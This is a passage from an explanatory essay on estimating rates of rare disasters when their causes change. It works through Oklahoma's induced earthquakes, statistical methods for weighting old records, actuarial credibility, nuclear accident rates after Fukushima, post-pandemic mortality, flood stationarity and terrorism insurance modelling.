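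A better check on the 5–12% figure is to compare it with the share of the area that shook hard enough to cause damage. If the figure was right on average, roughly 5–12% of the area should have shaken that hard during the year. In a 2017 paper, Petersen and colleagues used a model of ground motion to estimate the share at 5.5% when counting earthquakes of magnitude 4.7 or more, and 9.1% when counting those down to magnitude 4. The first estimate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 17%, given the model's uncertainty. The researchers called these comparisons informal, and one year with a few large earthquakes cannot confirm a probability very precisely.

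The overall number of earthquakes was below the forecast. Oklahoma's count at magnitude 2.7 or more fell from about 4,000 in 2015 to 2,500 in 2016, and the northern parts of Texas and Arkansas had none of that size. The forecast had assumed that recent rates would continue, and it used no data on current or planned injection. Averaging over two years would not have corrected this, because in raw counts any mixture of the 2015 rate and the 2014–2015 average gives between 3,250 and 4,000, which is still well above 2,500.

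Oklahoma had fewer earthquakes in 2016 than in 2015, but the year was no safer. The earthquakes released more energy in total because three of them reached magnitude 5. Four had a magnitude of at least 4.7, and USGS classed one of these as dependent on another, leaving three independent ones. With 1.5 independent earthquakes of that size expected, the chance of three or more is about 19%, so the year's damage is consistent with bad luck even though the earthquake rate was already falling.

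The 2017 forecast applied the same method to the new data and was lower, though still far above the level before 2009. Petersen and colleagues noted that the number of earthquakes had fallen fastest in the last six months of 2016, and suggested adding a forecast based on six months of data.

### After injection fell

Injection began to fall rapidly in mid-2015, several months before the 2016 forecast came out. Oil prices had dropped, and the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, had started to restrict disposal. In March 2015 it told the operators of 347 wells to document how close each well was to the basement. Operators who could not do so had to fill the bottom of the well with cement, and they had done this at 181 wells by the end of the year. In 2016 the state ordered a 40% cut in the volume injected in the most susceptible areas, according to *Earthquake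 hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*. After the Pawnee earthquake, state and federal regulators shut another 32 wells and reduced injection at 35.

By March 2018, injection had fallen about 50% from its peak and the earthquake rate about 80%. Langenbruch and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the earthquake rate depends on the square of the speed at which pressure is rising, so if pressure rises half as fast, there are a quarter as many earthquakes. This also explains why the rate could fall while the pressure at depth was still rising. They used the model to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for 2018 to 2020, assuming injection stayed at its March 2018 level.

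The next table compares their forecasts with the Oklahoma counts from Murray and colleagues and with a simple forecast that repeats the previous year's count. Langenbruch and colleagues also included southern Kansas, but their 2017 total of 294 was close to the Oklahoma figure of 302.

| Year | Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more | Previous year's count | Forecast by Langenbruch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
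| 2015 | 901 | – | – |
| 2016 | 619 | 901 | – |
| 2017 | 302 | 619 | – |
| 2018 | 195 | 302 | 190 |
| 2019 | 65 | 195 | 130 |
| 2020 | 39 | 65 | 100 |
| 2021 | 29 | 39 | – |

Forecasts that repeated the previous year's count were too high every year, by between a third and a factor of three. The pressure model was more accurate in 2018 and 2019 but less accurate in 2020, though its 2020 forecast was made two years earlier, while the simple method used the 2019 count.

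Mixing in the old rate of two earthquakes a year at a fixed weight would not have given the right answer every year, because the rate changed in response to injection. The old rate would have needed a weight of 31% in 2016, 67% in 2019 and 27% in 2021.

Other studies found that injection data improve forecasts. In *Hydromechanical earthquake nucleation model forecasts onset, peak, and falling rates*, Norbeck and Rubinstein (2019) modelled 902 disposal wells and reproduced the start, peak and decline of the surge. *Forecasting induced seismicity in Oklahoma using machine learning methods* cites a comparison in which models with injection data outperformed a standard model that used only past earthquakes.

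Researchers are less sure how much of the decline regulation caused. Murray and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the market from those of the rules, yet conclude that coordinated action must have driven the decline. Skoumal and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of plugging back wells by comparing several models with the observed rates. They estimated that without it the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times as high. However, *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* found that the number of earthquakes per unit of water tends to level off even without intervention. Regulation's share of the decline matters for forecasts beyond a year or two, because a recovery in oil prices could increase water injection again but would not remove the cement from plugged-back wells.

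The rate of large earthquakes may fall more slowly than the rate of small ones. Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes*, calculated that sinking wastewater could keep raising the pressure below some wells for more than ten years after a large cut in injection. The state seismologist, Jake Walter, also expected the earthquakes to last at least another decade (Claims Journal, 2019). In January 2022, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake near Clyde led the regulator to shut seven more wells. Murray and colleagues count four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2009 to 2021, and the Seismological Society of America had counted five by November 2024.

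The latest counts are close to the old rate. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Oklahoma Seismicity Bulletin, September 2025* (2025) lists three earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, and the other five issues from July to December list none. At the natural rate of two a year, the chance of at least three in six months is about 8%, so these counts alone are consistent with a full return to that rate. However, smaller earthquakes suggest that activity is still above the natural rate. The six bulletins list 100 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, whereas two a year at magnitude 3 or more would normally go with about 10 in six months. Swarms can produce an unusually high share of small earthquakes, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold excess.

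### Letting the rate follow its cause

By 2019, Oklahoma's 2015 earthquake rate had become a poor guide, as the older rate had been in 2015. A forecast that treated the surge as permanent would have been wrong by a factor of 30 in 2021, almost as large an error as a 2008 forecast would have made for 2011. Forecasters should lower the rate when its cause subsides as readily as they raise it when the cause grows, allowing for any delay. At the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, three earthquakes of about magnitude 4.5 struck in the year after injection stopped, so an immediate return to the natural rate would have been premature.

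The cause can also move to other regions. While Oklahoma's earthquakes declined, the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico had six earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2020 and November 2024. Once operators begin injecting on a similar scale in a new oilfield, its long quiet record is weak evidence that earthquakes will remain rare there, though the size of the increase will depend on the local faults.

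The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical region with 4 disasters in 200 years. Suppose investigators trace its one recent disaster to the new cause. The best estimate of the total rate is then 0.12 a year, with 0.02 from the old causes and 0.10 from the new one. If use of the new technology later halves and the risk is proportional to use, the total falls to 0.07. If the risk depends on the square of use, as it did with pressure in Oklahoma, the total falls to 0.045. If use ends altogether, the total returns to 0.02. A forecaster who could measure use of the technology could lower the estimate as soon as use fell and any delayed effects had passed, while one who watched only the disasters would need 25 years without one to rule out the rate of 0.12 at the usual 5% level.

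## How much of the old record to keep

In Oklahoma, forecasters could rely on the latest year because it contained thousands of earthquakes. The hypothetical region has had only one disaster since its new cause appeared, so its forecaster has to decide what the 200 earlier years are still worth. There are five main options:

- Pool all the years. This makes sense when the new cause is probably minor.
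- Drop the old record. This makes sense after a large change, once there are plenty of new data.
- Discount the old record, for example by counting each old year as a tenth of a new one. This suits cases where the old conditions partly resemble the new ones.
- Average a forecast that assumes a break with one that assumes none. This suits a forecaster who is unsure whether anything has changed.
- Estimate the old and new causes separately and add the results. This works when the new cause leaves the old ones unaffected and investigators can tell which cause was responsible for each disaster.

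The table applies all five methods to the region. The first three rows use the gamma–Poisson update with a = 0.5 and b = 0, which adds half an imaginary disaster and no imaginary years, so that a decade without disasters does not produce a rate of zero. The last two rows need further assumptions, which the sections on those methods explain.

| Method | Calculation | Rate per year | Rate if the last decade had been quiet |
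|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | (0.5 + 5) ÷ 210 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Drop the old record | (0.5 + 1) ÷ 10 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Discount it to one-tenth | (0.5 + 0.4 + 1) ÷ (20 + 10) | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| Average "break" and "no break" | 0.49 × 0.10 + 0.51 × 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| Separate the causes | 4.5 ÷ 210 + 2 ÷ 30 | 0.088 | 0.055 |

The highest rate is almost six times the lowest. Without the half disaster, the rate from the new decade alone would be 0.10 instead of 0.15. The 90% interval is 0.011 to 0.047 for the pooled rate, 0.011 to 0.15 for the discounted rate, and 0.018 to 0.39 for the new decade alone. Each interval is calculated as if its weighting of the old record were correct, so the narrowest is not necessarily the most trustworthy.

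### Bias and variance

If the rate has changed, old data add a systematic error, or bias, by pulling the estimate towards a value that is no longer correct. But they also reduce the variance, which is the scatter due to luck, because a count over 210 years depends less on luck than a count over ten. The mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a biased estimate can still be more accurate than an unbiased one with a higher variance.

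Suppose the region's old rate was 0.02 and the new rate is 0.10. If we ignore the half disaster, the pooled estimate averages 5/210, or 0.024, which is 0.076 too low. Its scatter is only 0.011, so its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.077. The estimate from the new decade alone is right on average, but its scatter is 0.10, which makes its typical error 0.10 as well, larger than the pooled estimate's.

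| True rate now | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, new decade only | Typical error, old record at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (no change) | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 0.20 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.129 |

Pooling is more accurate than using the new decade alone unless the rate has risen more than sevenfold. With 50 years of new data, that threshold falls to a little over threefold. If the true rate is 0.10, the best weight for the old record is about one-thirteenth, so the one-tenth in the table is close to ideal, though a forecaster could not know this in advance.

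Squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, but for someone building a sea wall, an underestimate is probably worse. After the rate rises, pooling nearly always underestimates it, which is a reason to give the old record less weight than the table suggests.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied this trade-off for economic forecasts. They showed that the best share of pre-break data to keep is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the data became noisier at the break. Their proof assumes that the forecasting variables are independent of the random errors, which is often untrue in economics, so they also ran simulations.

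The next table gives some of their results for records of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by the error from using the whole record, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Change at the break | New data only, date known | New data only, date estimated | Average of forecasts from many windows, no date needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.03 |
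| Small change in the relationship | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large change in the relationship | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Four times as much noise, same relationship | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

Dropping the old data worked best after a large break. When the break was small, a simple average of forecasts from windows of different lengths beat any method that first had to estimate the date of the break. Knowing the date reduced the error in both cases.

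Pesaran and Timmermann also tried calculating the ideal share of old data from the estimated date and size of the break. This generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in those estimates outweighed the gain from keeping some of it. Fine-tuning the weights is even less promising for the hypothetical region, where the only evidence of the break's size is a single event.

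### Averaging "break" and "no break"

Averaging over hypotheses avoids having to decide whether the rate has changed. Suppose the forecaster thinks the region's rate is now either 0.02, as before, or 0.10, and gives the higher rate a prior chance of 0.3. The expected rate is then 0.044 before the new decade begins. One disaster in ten years changes it as follows:

1. The probability of exactly one disaster in ten years is 0.368 at the higher rate and 0.164 at the lower.
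2. Multiplying each by its prior chance gives 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.110 and 0.7 × 0.164 = 0.115.
3. The posterior chance of the higher rate is 0.110/(0.110 + 0.115), or 0.49.
4. The expected rate is 0.49 × 0.10 + 0.51 × 0.02, or 0.059.

If the decade passes without a disaster, the chance of the higher rate falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and the expected rate falls to 0.033, which is still above the old rate of 0.02. One quiet decade is only modest evidence that nothing has changed, because a region with a rate of 0.10 would have one 37% of the time. The expected rate would fall to 0.022 after about 35 quiet years.

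The prior chance matters about as much as the data do.

| Prior chance of the higher rate | Expected rate after one disaster | Expected rate after none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.045 |

This prior has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, or from how often similar new causes have raised similar rates elsewhere, because the region's own record cannot supply it. Using 0.10 as the only alternative is also a strong assumption. If the new technology could raise the rate to 0.5, or bring safeguards that lower it to 0.01, the forecaster should add those hypotheses.

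An averaged rate can give wrong answers in further calculations. At a constant rate of 0.059, the chance of at least one disaster in the next decade would be 45%. The correct figure is 40%, the weighted average of the chances under the two hypotheses (63% and 18%). Uncertainty about the rate makes both a quiet decade and a very bad one more likely than they would be at a constant average rate.

### Credibility

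Insurers faced the problem of combining a short record with a broader one long before computers made Bayesian calculations easy. When an employer with three years of claims asks for a quote, an actuary usually calculates

new estimate = Z × (rate in the employer's own data) + (1 − Z) × (prior estimate),

where the prior estimate is typically the average for similar employers. Z is the credibility of the employer's data and lies between 0 and 1. In 1967, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave the formula its modern justification, with

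Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of years of data. The constant k is the variance in one year's results due to chance, divided by the variance in true rates across risks. If results are mostly luck, k is large and the employer's own data get little weight. They get more weight if true rates differ widely, because k is then small and the group average is a poor guide to any one member's rate.

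For Poisson events with a gamma prior, k equals b, and the formula gives the same answer as the Bayesian update. For other priors, it gives the best straight-line approximation and needs only a mean and two variances. The approximation is close for the region, where the rate has a 0.3 chance of being 0.10 and a 0.7 chance of being 0.02. The mean is 0.044, and the chance variance in one year is also 0.044 because a Poisson count's variance equals its mean. The variance between the two possible rates is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.08², or 0.00134. So k is 0.044/0.00134, about 33 years, and Z is 10/43, or 0.23. The estimate is 0.23 × 0.10 + 0.77 × 0.044, or 0.057, compared with 0.059 from the full calculation.

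A k of 33 years means that the new record would need to cover 33 years to get half the weight. The prior estimate is 0.044 rather than the old rate of 0.02 because it allows for a possible break. An actuary who used the old rate instead, with the same Z, would get 0.039 and would in effect ignore the reasons for expecting a rise.

### Risks that drift

Bühlmann's formula gives every year of data the same weight, which is right only if the underlying risk stays constant. Jones and Gerber (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, worked out what to do when it drifts. In their scheme, each year's premium is a weighted average of the previous year's premium and the previous year's claims:

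next premium = (1 − Z) × last premium + Z × last claims.

If the risk is constant, Z shrinks each year so that all past years have equal weight. If the risk takes a random step each year, Z settles at a constant value and the weights fall geometrically with age. Last year's claims have a weight of Z, the year before's Z(1 − Z), the one before that Z(1 − Z)², and so on.

The constant, Z, depends on the ratio of two variances. Let V be the chance variance in one year's claims and δ the variance of one year's change in the underlying risk. Z is then the positive solution of VZ² + δZ − δ = 0. When δ is much smaller than V, Z is roughly the square root of δ/V. If δ is 1% of V, for example, Z is about 9.5%, and a year's data lose half their weight in about seven years.

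In *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, Mahler (1990) tested such schemes on unusually clean data, the results of 16 American baseball teams from 1901 to 1960. A team's losses stand in for an insured firm's claims. The correlation between a team's results was about 0.64 for successive seasons and about 0.29 for seasons five years apart. For seasons more than about ten years apart, it was no longer statistically significant.

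In one of the two leagues, predicting that every team would lose half its games gave a mean squared error of 0.0091, and predicting that each would repeat its last season gave 0.0059. Giving last season a credibility of 68% and the league average the rest reduced the error to 0.0049. Adding older seasons at equal weight raised the error across both leagues from 0.0052 with one season to 0.0070 with ten. When Mahler let each season have its own weight, ten seasons gave an error of 0.0047, with more than half the weight on the latest season. Any credibility between 50% and 70% did about equally well for the ten-season average, so an approximate value is good enough.

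The error in the first league also rose, from 0.0049 to 0.0066, when the latest season's results were not yet available. That is a larger increase than most errors in the weights would cause. Insurers often face such delays because claims take time to settle.

Estimating the rate of rare disasters requires a longer record than estimating a baseball team's strength, even when the rate drifts. A team played about 150 games a season, so one season revealed a lot about its current strength. For the hypothetical region, V is about 0.02. If the region's rate typically drifts by 0.001 a year, or 5% of its value, then δ is 0.000001, Z is 0.7%, and the weight of a year's data takes almost a century to halve.

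Geometric fading also suits gradual change better than a sudden new cause, because it gives the last year before the cause appeared almost the same weight as the first year after it. If the date is known, it makes more sense to give everything before it a lower weight, as the one-tenth discount does.

### Estimating old and new causes separately

When the new cause simply adds to the old ones, all 210 years count in full as evidence about the old causes. If investigators trace the recent disaster to the new cause, the old causes have produced 4 disasters in that time, and their estimated rate is 4.5/210, or 0.021. The new cause has produced 1 disaster in 10 years, so its rate depends heavily on the prior.

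The table uses three gamma priors for the new cause. The first is the one with half an imaginary disaster. The second has one imaginary disaster in 20 imaginary years, and the third has one in 100. A forecaster might choose either of these last two after studying accidents with similar technologies.

| Prior for the new cause | Total rate if the new cause was responsible | Total rate if an old cause was responsible |
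|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.171 | 0.076 |
| a = 1, b = 20 (mean 0.05) | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| a = 1, b = 100 (mean 0.01) | 0.040 | 0.035 |

The old causes contribute between 0.021 and 0.026 in every case, so nearly all of the disagreement is about the new cause. This disagreement would last a long time. If the new cause produced ten disasters in its first century, the three priors would still give estimated rates of 0.105, 0.092 and 0.055 for it.

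When nobody can establish which cause was responsible, the forecaster can work out how likely each explanation is and average the two columns using those probabilities as weights. With the middle prior, the chance that the new cause was responsible is about 61%, and the averaged total is 0.077.

Adding up estimates for several causes that have had no events exaggerates the total, as it does with rule-of-three ceilings. If five new causes have each gone ten years without a disaster, the prior with half an imaginary disaster gives each a rate of 0.05 a year, which adds up to 0.25 disasters a year. Setting a prior for the total rate from all new causes and dividing it among them avoids this.

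### Nuclear accidents after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows how much the treatment of old data can matter. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten accidents since 1959 in which a reactor core at least partly melted, treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one. They measured exposure in reactor-years, the total number of years that all reactors had operated. They then used four models to compare estimates with and without Fukushima. The last column of the table multiplies their 2011 rates by the 433 reactors they assumed were operating.

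| Model | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years, 2011 | Change | Accidents a year worldwide at the 2011 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% | 0.29 |
| Constant rate, prior from engineering studies | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% | 0.19 |
| Steady trend over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times | 0.014 |
| Discounted past | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times | 0.85 |

The same accident raised the estimated risk by 8% in one estimate and by a factor of 44 in another. The abstract gives a factor of ten, but the two rates in the results differ by a factor of 44.

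The constant-rate models pool reactors from the 1960s with much safer modern ones. Nine of the ten accidents happened before 1990, and none happened from 1990 to 2010, although those years account for about three-fifths of all reactor operation up to 2010. If the rate had been constant, the chance that all nine would happen before 1990 would be about 2 in 10,000. The 1990 cutoff was chosen with hindsight, but the evidence that the rate fell is still strong, so the estimate of 6.7 is almost certainly too high.

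The trend model allows for this improvement but assumes that it continued at a steady pace. By 2010 it implied a worldwide rate of about one accident every 240 years, which made Fukushima very surprising. A model with only a starting rate and a slope cannot show a safety trend leveling off.

In the fourth model, both the accident count and the reactor-years lose about a fifth of their weight each year, and the underlying rate can also grow or shrink. Most of the record therefore counts for little. The year 2011 alone, with one accident in 433 reactor-years, would give a rate of 23 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the model gives 19.5. At that rate the world should expect a core meltdown about every 14 months, whereas it had seen ten in 53 years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase on the grounds that Fukushima exposed weak regulation and a neglect of natural hazards, problems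 that probably exist elsewhere too. This is a good argument for raising the estimate, but it does not justify discarding decades of operating data.

An estimated hazard rate can jump even when the true rate has not changed. The tsunami risk and the weak regulator were there before March 2011, so the Fukushima accident revealed a danger that had existed for years. If a model discounts old data quickly, its estimates will show this discovery as a sudden rise in the danger. A forecaster should therefore revise the estimate for the earlier years as well.

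The rate of forgetting also depended on which accidents were counted. When less serious accidents were included, the estimated rate at which past accidents lost weight rose from 19% to 32% a year. In the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) found evidence against independence only when they included less serious events. The case for discounting older accidents is therefore weakest for the major disasters that people worry about most.

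Engineering studies are another source of evidence, but they can dominate the estimate. *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) gives a design figure of one large release of radioactivity in 10 million reactor-years for a modern European reactor, and an observed frequency of about one in 10,000 for past reactors. If a forecaster treated the design figure as one imaginary accident in 10 million reactor-years, the 15,000 or so reactor-years of real experience would get a credibility weight of about 0.15%. Bizet and Lévêque point out that such studies assume perfect compliance with safety rules and no unknown dangers. Since Fukushima contradicted the first assumption, the design figure deserves much less weight than 10 million reactor-years of real experience would.

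### Death rates after the pandemic

British pension schemes and life insurers forecast death rates with a model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), an actuarial research body. Covid-19 made recent death rates abnormal, and nobody knew how useful they were for forecasting later ones.

The 2020 to 2023 versions of the CMI's model ignored the data for 2020 and 2021 and gave reduced weight to 2022 and 2023, according to Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows rise in cohort life expectancy*. CMI (2025) explains that this kept the projections smooth and sensible but did not reflect the actual course of mortality during the pandemic.

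The 2024 version is a separate-cause estimate. It gives every year full weight and divides mortality into an underlying rate and an "overlay" for the pandemic. The overlay jumps in 2020 and halves each year after that.

CMI figures for England and Wales show why the separation helps. Compared with the 2015–2019 average, age-adjusted death rates were about 10% higher in 2020, 4% higher in 2021, 1% higher in 2022, level in 2023, 4% lower in 2024 and 6% lower in 2025. A plain average of the six years is almost 1% above the earlier level, which would be a poor forecast for 2026. Suppose the pandemic added 10% in 2020 and half as much each year after that. Subtracting these amounts leaves underlying mortality equal to the 2015–2019 average in 2020, about 1% below it in each of the next three years, and 6% below it by 2025. The real model works on the same principle but estimates the size of the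 pandemic's effect from the data.

The fading schedule is still an assumption, and it does not fit every country. Excess deaths in the United States were about as high in 2021 as in 2020. When CMI applied the British schedule to American men, the fit was poor and the model showed underlying mortality rising in 2021 before it fell again. Keeping the overlay constant for two years and then halving it gave a more plausible result. If a forecaster misjudges how the effect of the new cause changes over time, the error ends up in the estimate for the old causes.

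A single schedule may also be wrong for some ages. In 2025, death rates were 7% below the 2015–2019 average for people aged 60 to 79 but 2% above it for those aged 20 to 59. In *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages*, Daneel, Bale and colleagues (2026) report that higher death rates from heart disease and cirrhosis among people aged 45 to 65 are fading only gradually. They doubt that an overlay that peaks in 2020 and is the same size at every age suits younger people. Ignoring the pandemic years would have hidden this difference between ages.

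Some forecasters may have been too quick to accept a lasting break from earlier mortality trends. *Predicting post-pandemic mortality*, by the reinsurer RGA, says that in 2020 the most common expectation was a return to pre-pandemic trends. Many actuaries later moved away from that view, and RGA now asks whether they did so too early. A forecaster who had averaged the two views could have adjusted the weight on each every year without abandoning either.

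Mortality modelers have data on hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, so they soon notice when a schedule is wrong. Comparable evidence for the hypothetical region might take decades to accumulate.

### Floods and the "death" of stationarity

Hydrologists have argued about whether to abandon constant rates altogether. Engineers traditionally size dams and levees by assuming stationarity, which means that river flows vary from year to year but the range and frequency of that variation stay the same. Milly and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Stationarity Is Dead* that human-caused climate change had made this an unsafe default, and they called for models in which the probability of a flood changes over time.

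Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) replied with *Stationarity Is Immortal!*, and Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) with *Stationarity Is Undead*. These critics objected that a changing-rate model needs a reliable account of how the rate will change, which a trend fitted to a few decades of floods rarely provides. Natural rivers can have runs of wet or dry decades that look like trends and then reverse. The critics did not deny that the climate is changing.

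The objection is an example of the bias-variance tradeoff. Suppose a river has 50 years of records, and engineers want to estimate the average annual peak flow at the midpoint of the next 50. Let s be the standard deviation of the annual peaks. If there is no trend, the historical average has a typical error of 0.14s. A straight line fitted to the same data and extended 50 years from the middle of the record has a typical error of 0.51s, whether or not there is a trend. The line is the better forecast only if the true average shifts by more than about 0.49s over those 50 years.

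*Predicting Nonstationary Flood Frequencies* (Luke et al., 2017) tested this on 1,250 American flood records, fitting models to the first half of each record and checking their forecasts against the second. Overall, the constant-rate model did best, and extending the fitted trend into the future was rarely the best choice. But where physical changes to the catchment, such as those due to human activity, had affected the first half of the record, the best method was to fit the trend and assume that the risk stayed at the level the trend had reached by the end of that half.

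Milly and colleagues were right that a long record does not justify assuming a constant rate when there is a known reason for change, but a more realistic model can still forecast worse, as their critics pointed out. The results from American rivers favour updating the rate for changes that have already happened and have a known cause, but not extending the trend without separate evidence that the cause will keep growing. For the hypothetical region, this means adding the new cause's current contribution to the old rate. A rise from 0.02 to 0.088 over ten years is no reason to expect another rise of the same size in the next ten, unless use of the new technology is also likely to grow.

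## Estimating a rate with almost no loss history: terrorism insurance

In September 2001, American property insurers had almost no loss history for terrorism, whereas engineers adding a new cause to an old flood rate often have decades of measurements. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people and cost insurers $145 million, according to Seaquist (2002), in *New Developments in Modeling of Catastrophic Events*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from RMS, a firm that sells catastrophe models, puts the insured loss at more than $40 billion, about 275 times as much.

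### Cover without a premium

Before the attacks, commercial property policies generally excluded war but not terrorism, so insurers covered terrorism without setting a price for it. Berkshire Hathaway owned General Re, one of the large reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). In November 2001 Berkshire's head, Warren Buffett, told shareholders that the whole industry had included terrorist acts in policies for other risks and received no extra premium (Insurance Journal, *Warren Buffett Explains $679M Loss, Gives Shareholders Update*, 2001).

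*Warren Buffett's 2001 Shareholder Letter* explained the mistake. When General Re priced property cover, it had allowed only for expected costs from windstorm, fire, explosion and earthquake. Buffett wrote that the industry had been "focusing on experience, rather than exposure", where experience means the losses insurers have already suffered and exposure means everything they could have to pay for, including events that have never happened.

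Buffett still thought experience was a good starting point for most insurance. For example, the number of large earthquakes in California over the past century helps anyone insuring the whole state. But experience can mislead even about an old hazard. Few shareholders sue company directors while share prices are rising, so insurance against such lawsuits looks very profitable late in a boom, just when dubious accounting is creating grounds for future claims. Buffett suggested that the right premium for covering the most expensive claims might then be five or more times what experience indicates.

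This diagnosis explains why insurers charged nothing for terrorism, but not what they should have charged. Setting a premium requires both the size of a possible loss and its rate, and exposure gives only the size. Buffett conceded that nobody knew the probability of, say, a nuclear explosion in a large city. Estimation was also only part of the failure, since Buffett admitted that he had recognised the danger before September 2001 and had not acted on it.

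### Exclusions and a federal backstop

Reinsurers reacted first. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Terrorism Insurance Coverage in the Aftermath of September 11th* (2002) cites an estimate that reinsurers would pay about $30 billion of a $50 billion loss, from worldwide capital of about $125 billion. State regulators do not control reinsurance contracts, so most major reinsurers simply announced that they would exclude terrorism from new and renewed contracts.

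The insurers who sold policies to businesses had less freedom to exclude terrorism. They could not exclude even war from workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries and deaths at work. If an attack killed everyone at a site with only 100 workers, the insurer could owe $50 million, at a typical death benefit of $500,000 each. About 30 states also required fire policies to cover the fires that follow an attack. The organisation that writes the industry's standard policy wording drafted a terrorism exclusion for property policies, but by April 2002 California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas had not approved it.

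In May 2002 the Academy called the frequency of extreme attacks "unpredictable" and argued that pooling, the basic method of insurance, does not work when nobody can determine the expected loss. Pooling averages out random variation in losses, but it does not correct a mistaken rate, because an insurer that sets the rate at a third of its true value makes the same error on every policy. Averaging also works less well for terrorism because one attack can damage many insured buildings at once.

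An exclusion protects the insurer from both problems by leaving the risk with the policyholder, who usually knows even less about the rate. After September 2001, exclusions sharply reduced the cover available for large buildings. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had held $3.5 billion of property cover, but the broker Aon estimated after the attacks that a single property could obtain at most $500 million to $1 billion. Insurers later excluded some cyber and AI losses too.

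In 2002, modelling firms offered insurers an alternative to excluding terrorism. AIR Worldwide, Seaquist's employer, presented a terrorism model, and Risk Management Solutions (RMS) launched another in September. In November, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover with commercial policies and committed the federal government to sharing very large losses.

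Under the terms in force in 2013, an insurer paid a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, and the government paid 85% of any loss above that. The programme covered up to $100 billion and applied only if the attack cost the industry at least $100 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and 15% of the other $500 million, a total of $275 million. The insurer still needs a rate to set a fair premium, but an error in that rate is much less likely to bankrupt it.

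Buffett worried that the proposals before Congress in late 2001 would lead to premiums based on exposure. *Insuring Against Catastrophe* (2001), a reader's letter in The Washington Post, objected that his position meant asking Congress to ignore sound insurance principles. Premiums based on exposure fall most heavily on the landmarks and city centres that most need cover. But if everyone pays the same, owners who feel safe have a reason to drop out, so the Academy thought a subsidy would fail unless the law fixed prices.

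### How a terrorism model obtains a rate

The early models combined similar ingredients, although each company arranged them differently. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. List the possible targets. RMS began with about 1,500 in the United States, according to Insurance Journal. AIR compiled a database of landmarks that included office towers, power plants, stadiums, courthouses and places of worship.
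2. List the ways of attacking them. The first RMS model had 16, from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons.
3. Ask experts how often each terrorist group will attack. AIR used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.
4. Allocate the attacks to targets. AIR first divided each group's attacks by type of target, weapon and place, then among individual landmarks according to their "trophy value".
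5. Subtract the attacks that the authorities will prevent. Ulrich (2006), in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, told Congress that RMS estimated the number of attempts per year and the share that security services would foil.
6. Calculate the damage from each remaining attack, including deaths, injuries and lost business.

The models drew on more data than the short list of American losses. By 2006 the RMS catalogue held over 24,000 terrorist events worldwide, including about 1,000 attacks since September 2001 that were at least as serious as a car bomb. Among jihadist attacks of that size, about 45% took place in a country's political or economic capital, and two-thirds in one of its five largest cities. RMS applied this pattern to the United States, so its model assigned a few cities far more of the risk than their populations alone would justify.

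Such data are better evidence for where attacks will happen than for how often. Attackers in many countries could easily share a preference for famous targets, but the number of attacks depends on local recruits, borders and policing. Ulrich said that RMS had to rely on informed supposition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From five opinions to a yearly loss

Suppose the new cause in the hypothetical region is sabotage by an armed group. An insurer asks five experts how many serious attacks the group will attempt each year. Their first answers are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3 and 6. After reading one another's reasons, they revise these to 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the insurer takes the median, 1. The experts expect the police to foil 90% of attempts, which leaves 0.1 successful attacks a year. The insurer divides that rate among targets and weapons and multiplies each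 part by an estimated loss.

| Attack | Share of successful attacks | Rate per year | Loss per attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb at the railway station | 50% | 0.050 | $40 million | $2 million |
| Car bomb in the office district | 40% | 0.040 | $100 million | $4 million |
| Truck bomb in the office district | 9% | 0.009 | $1 billion | $9 million |
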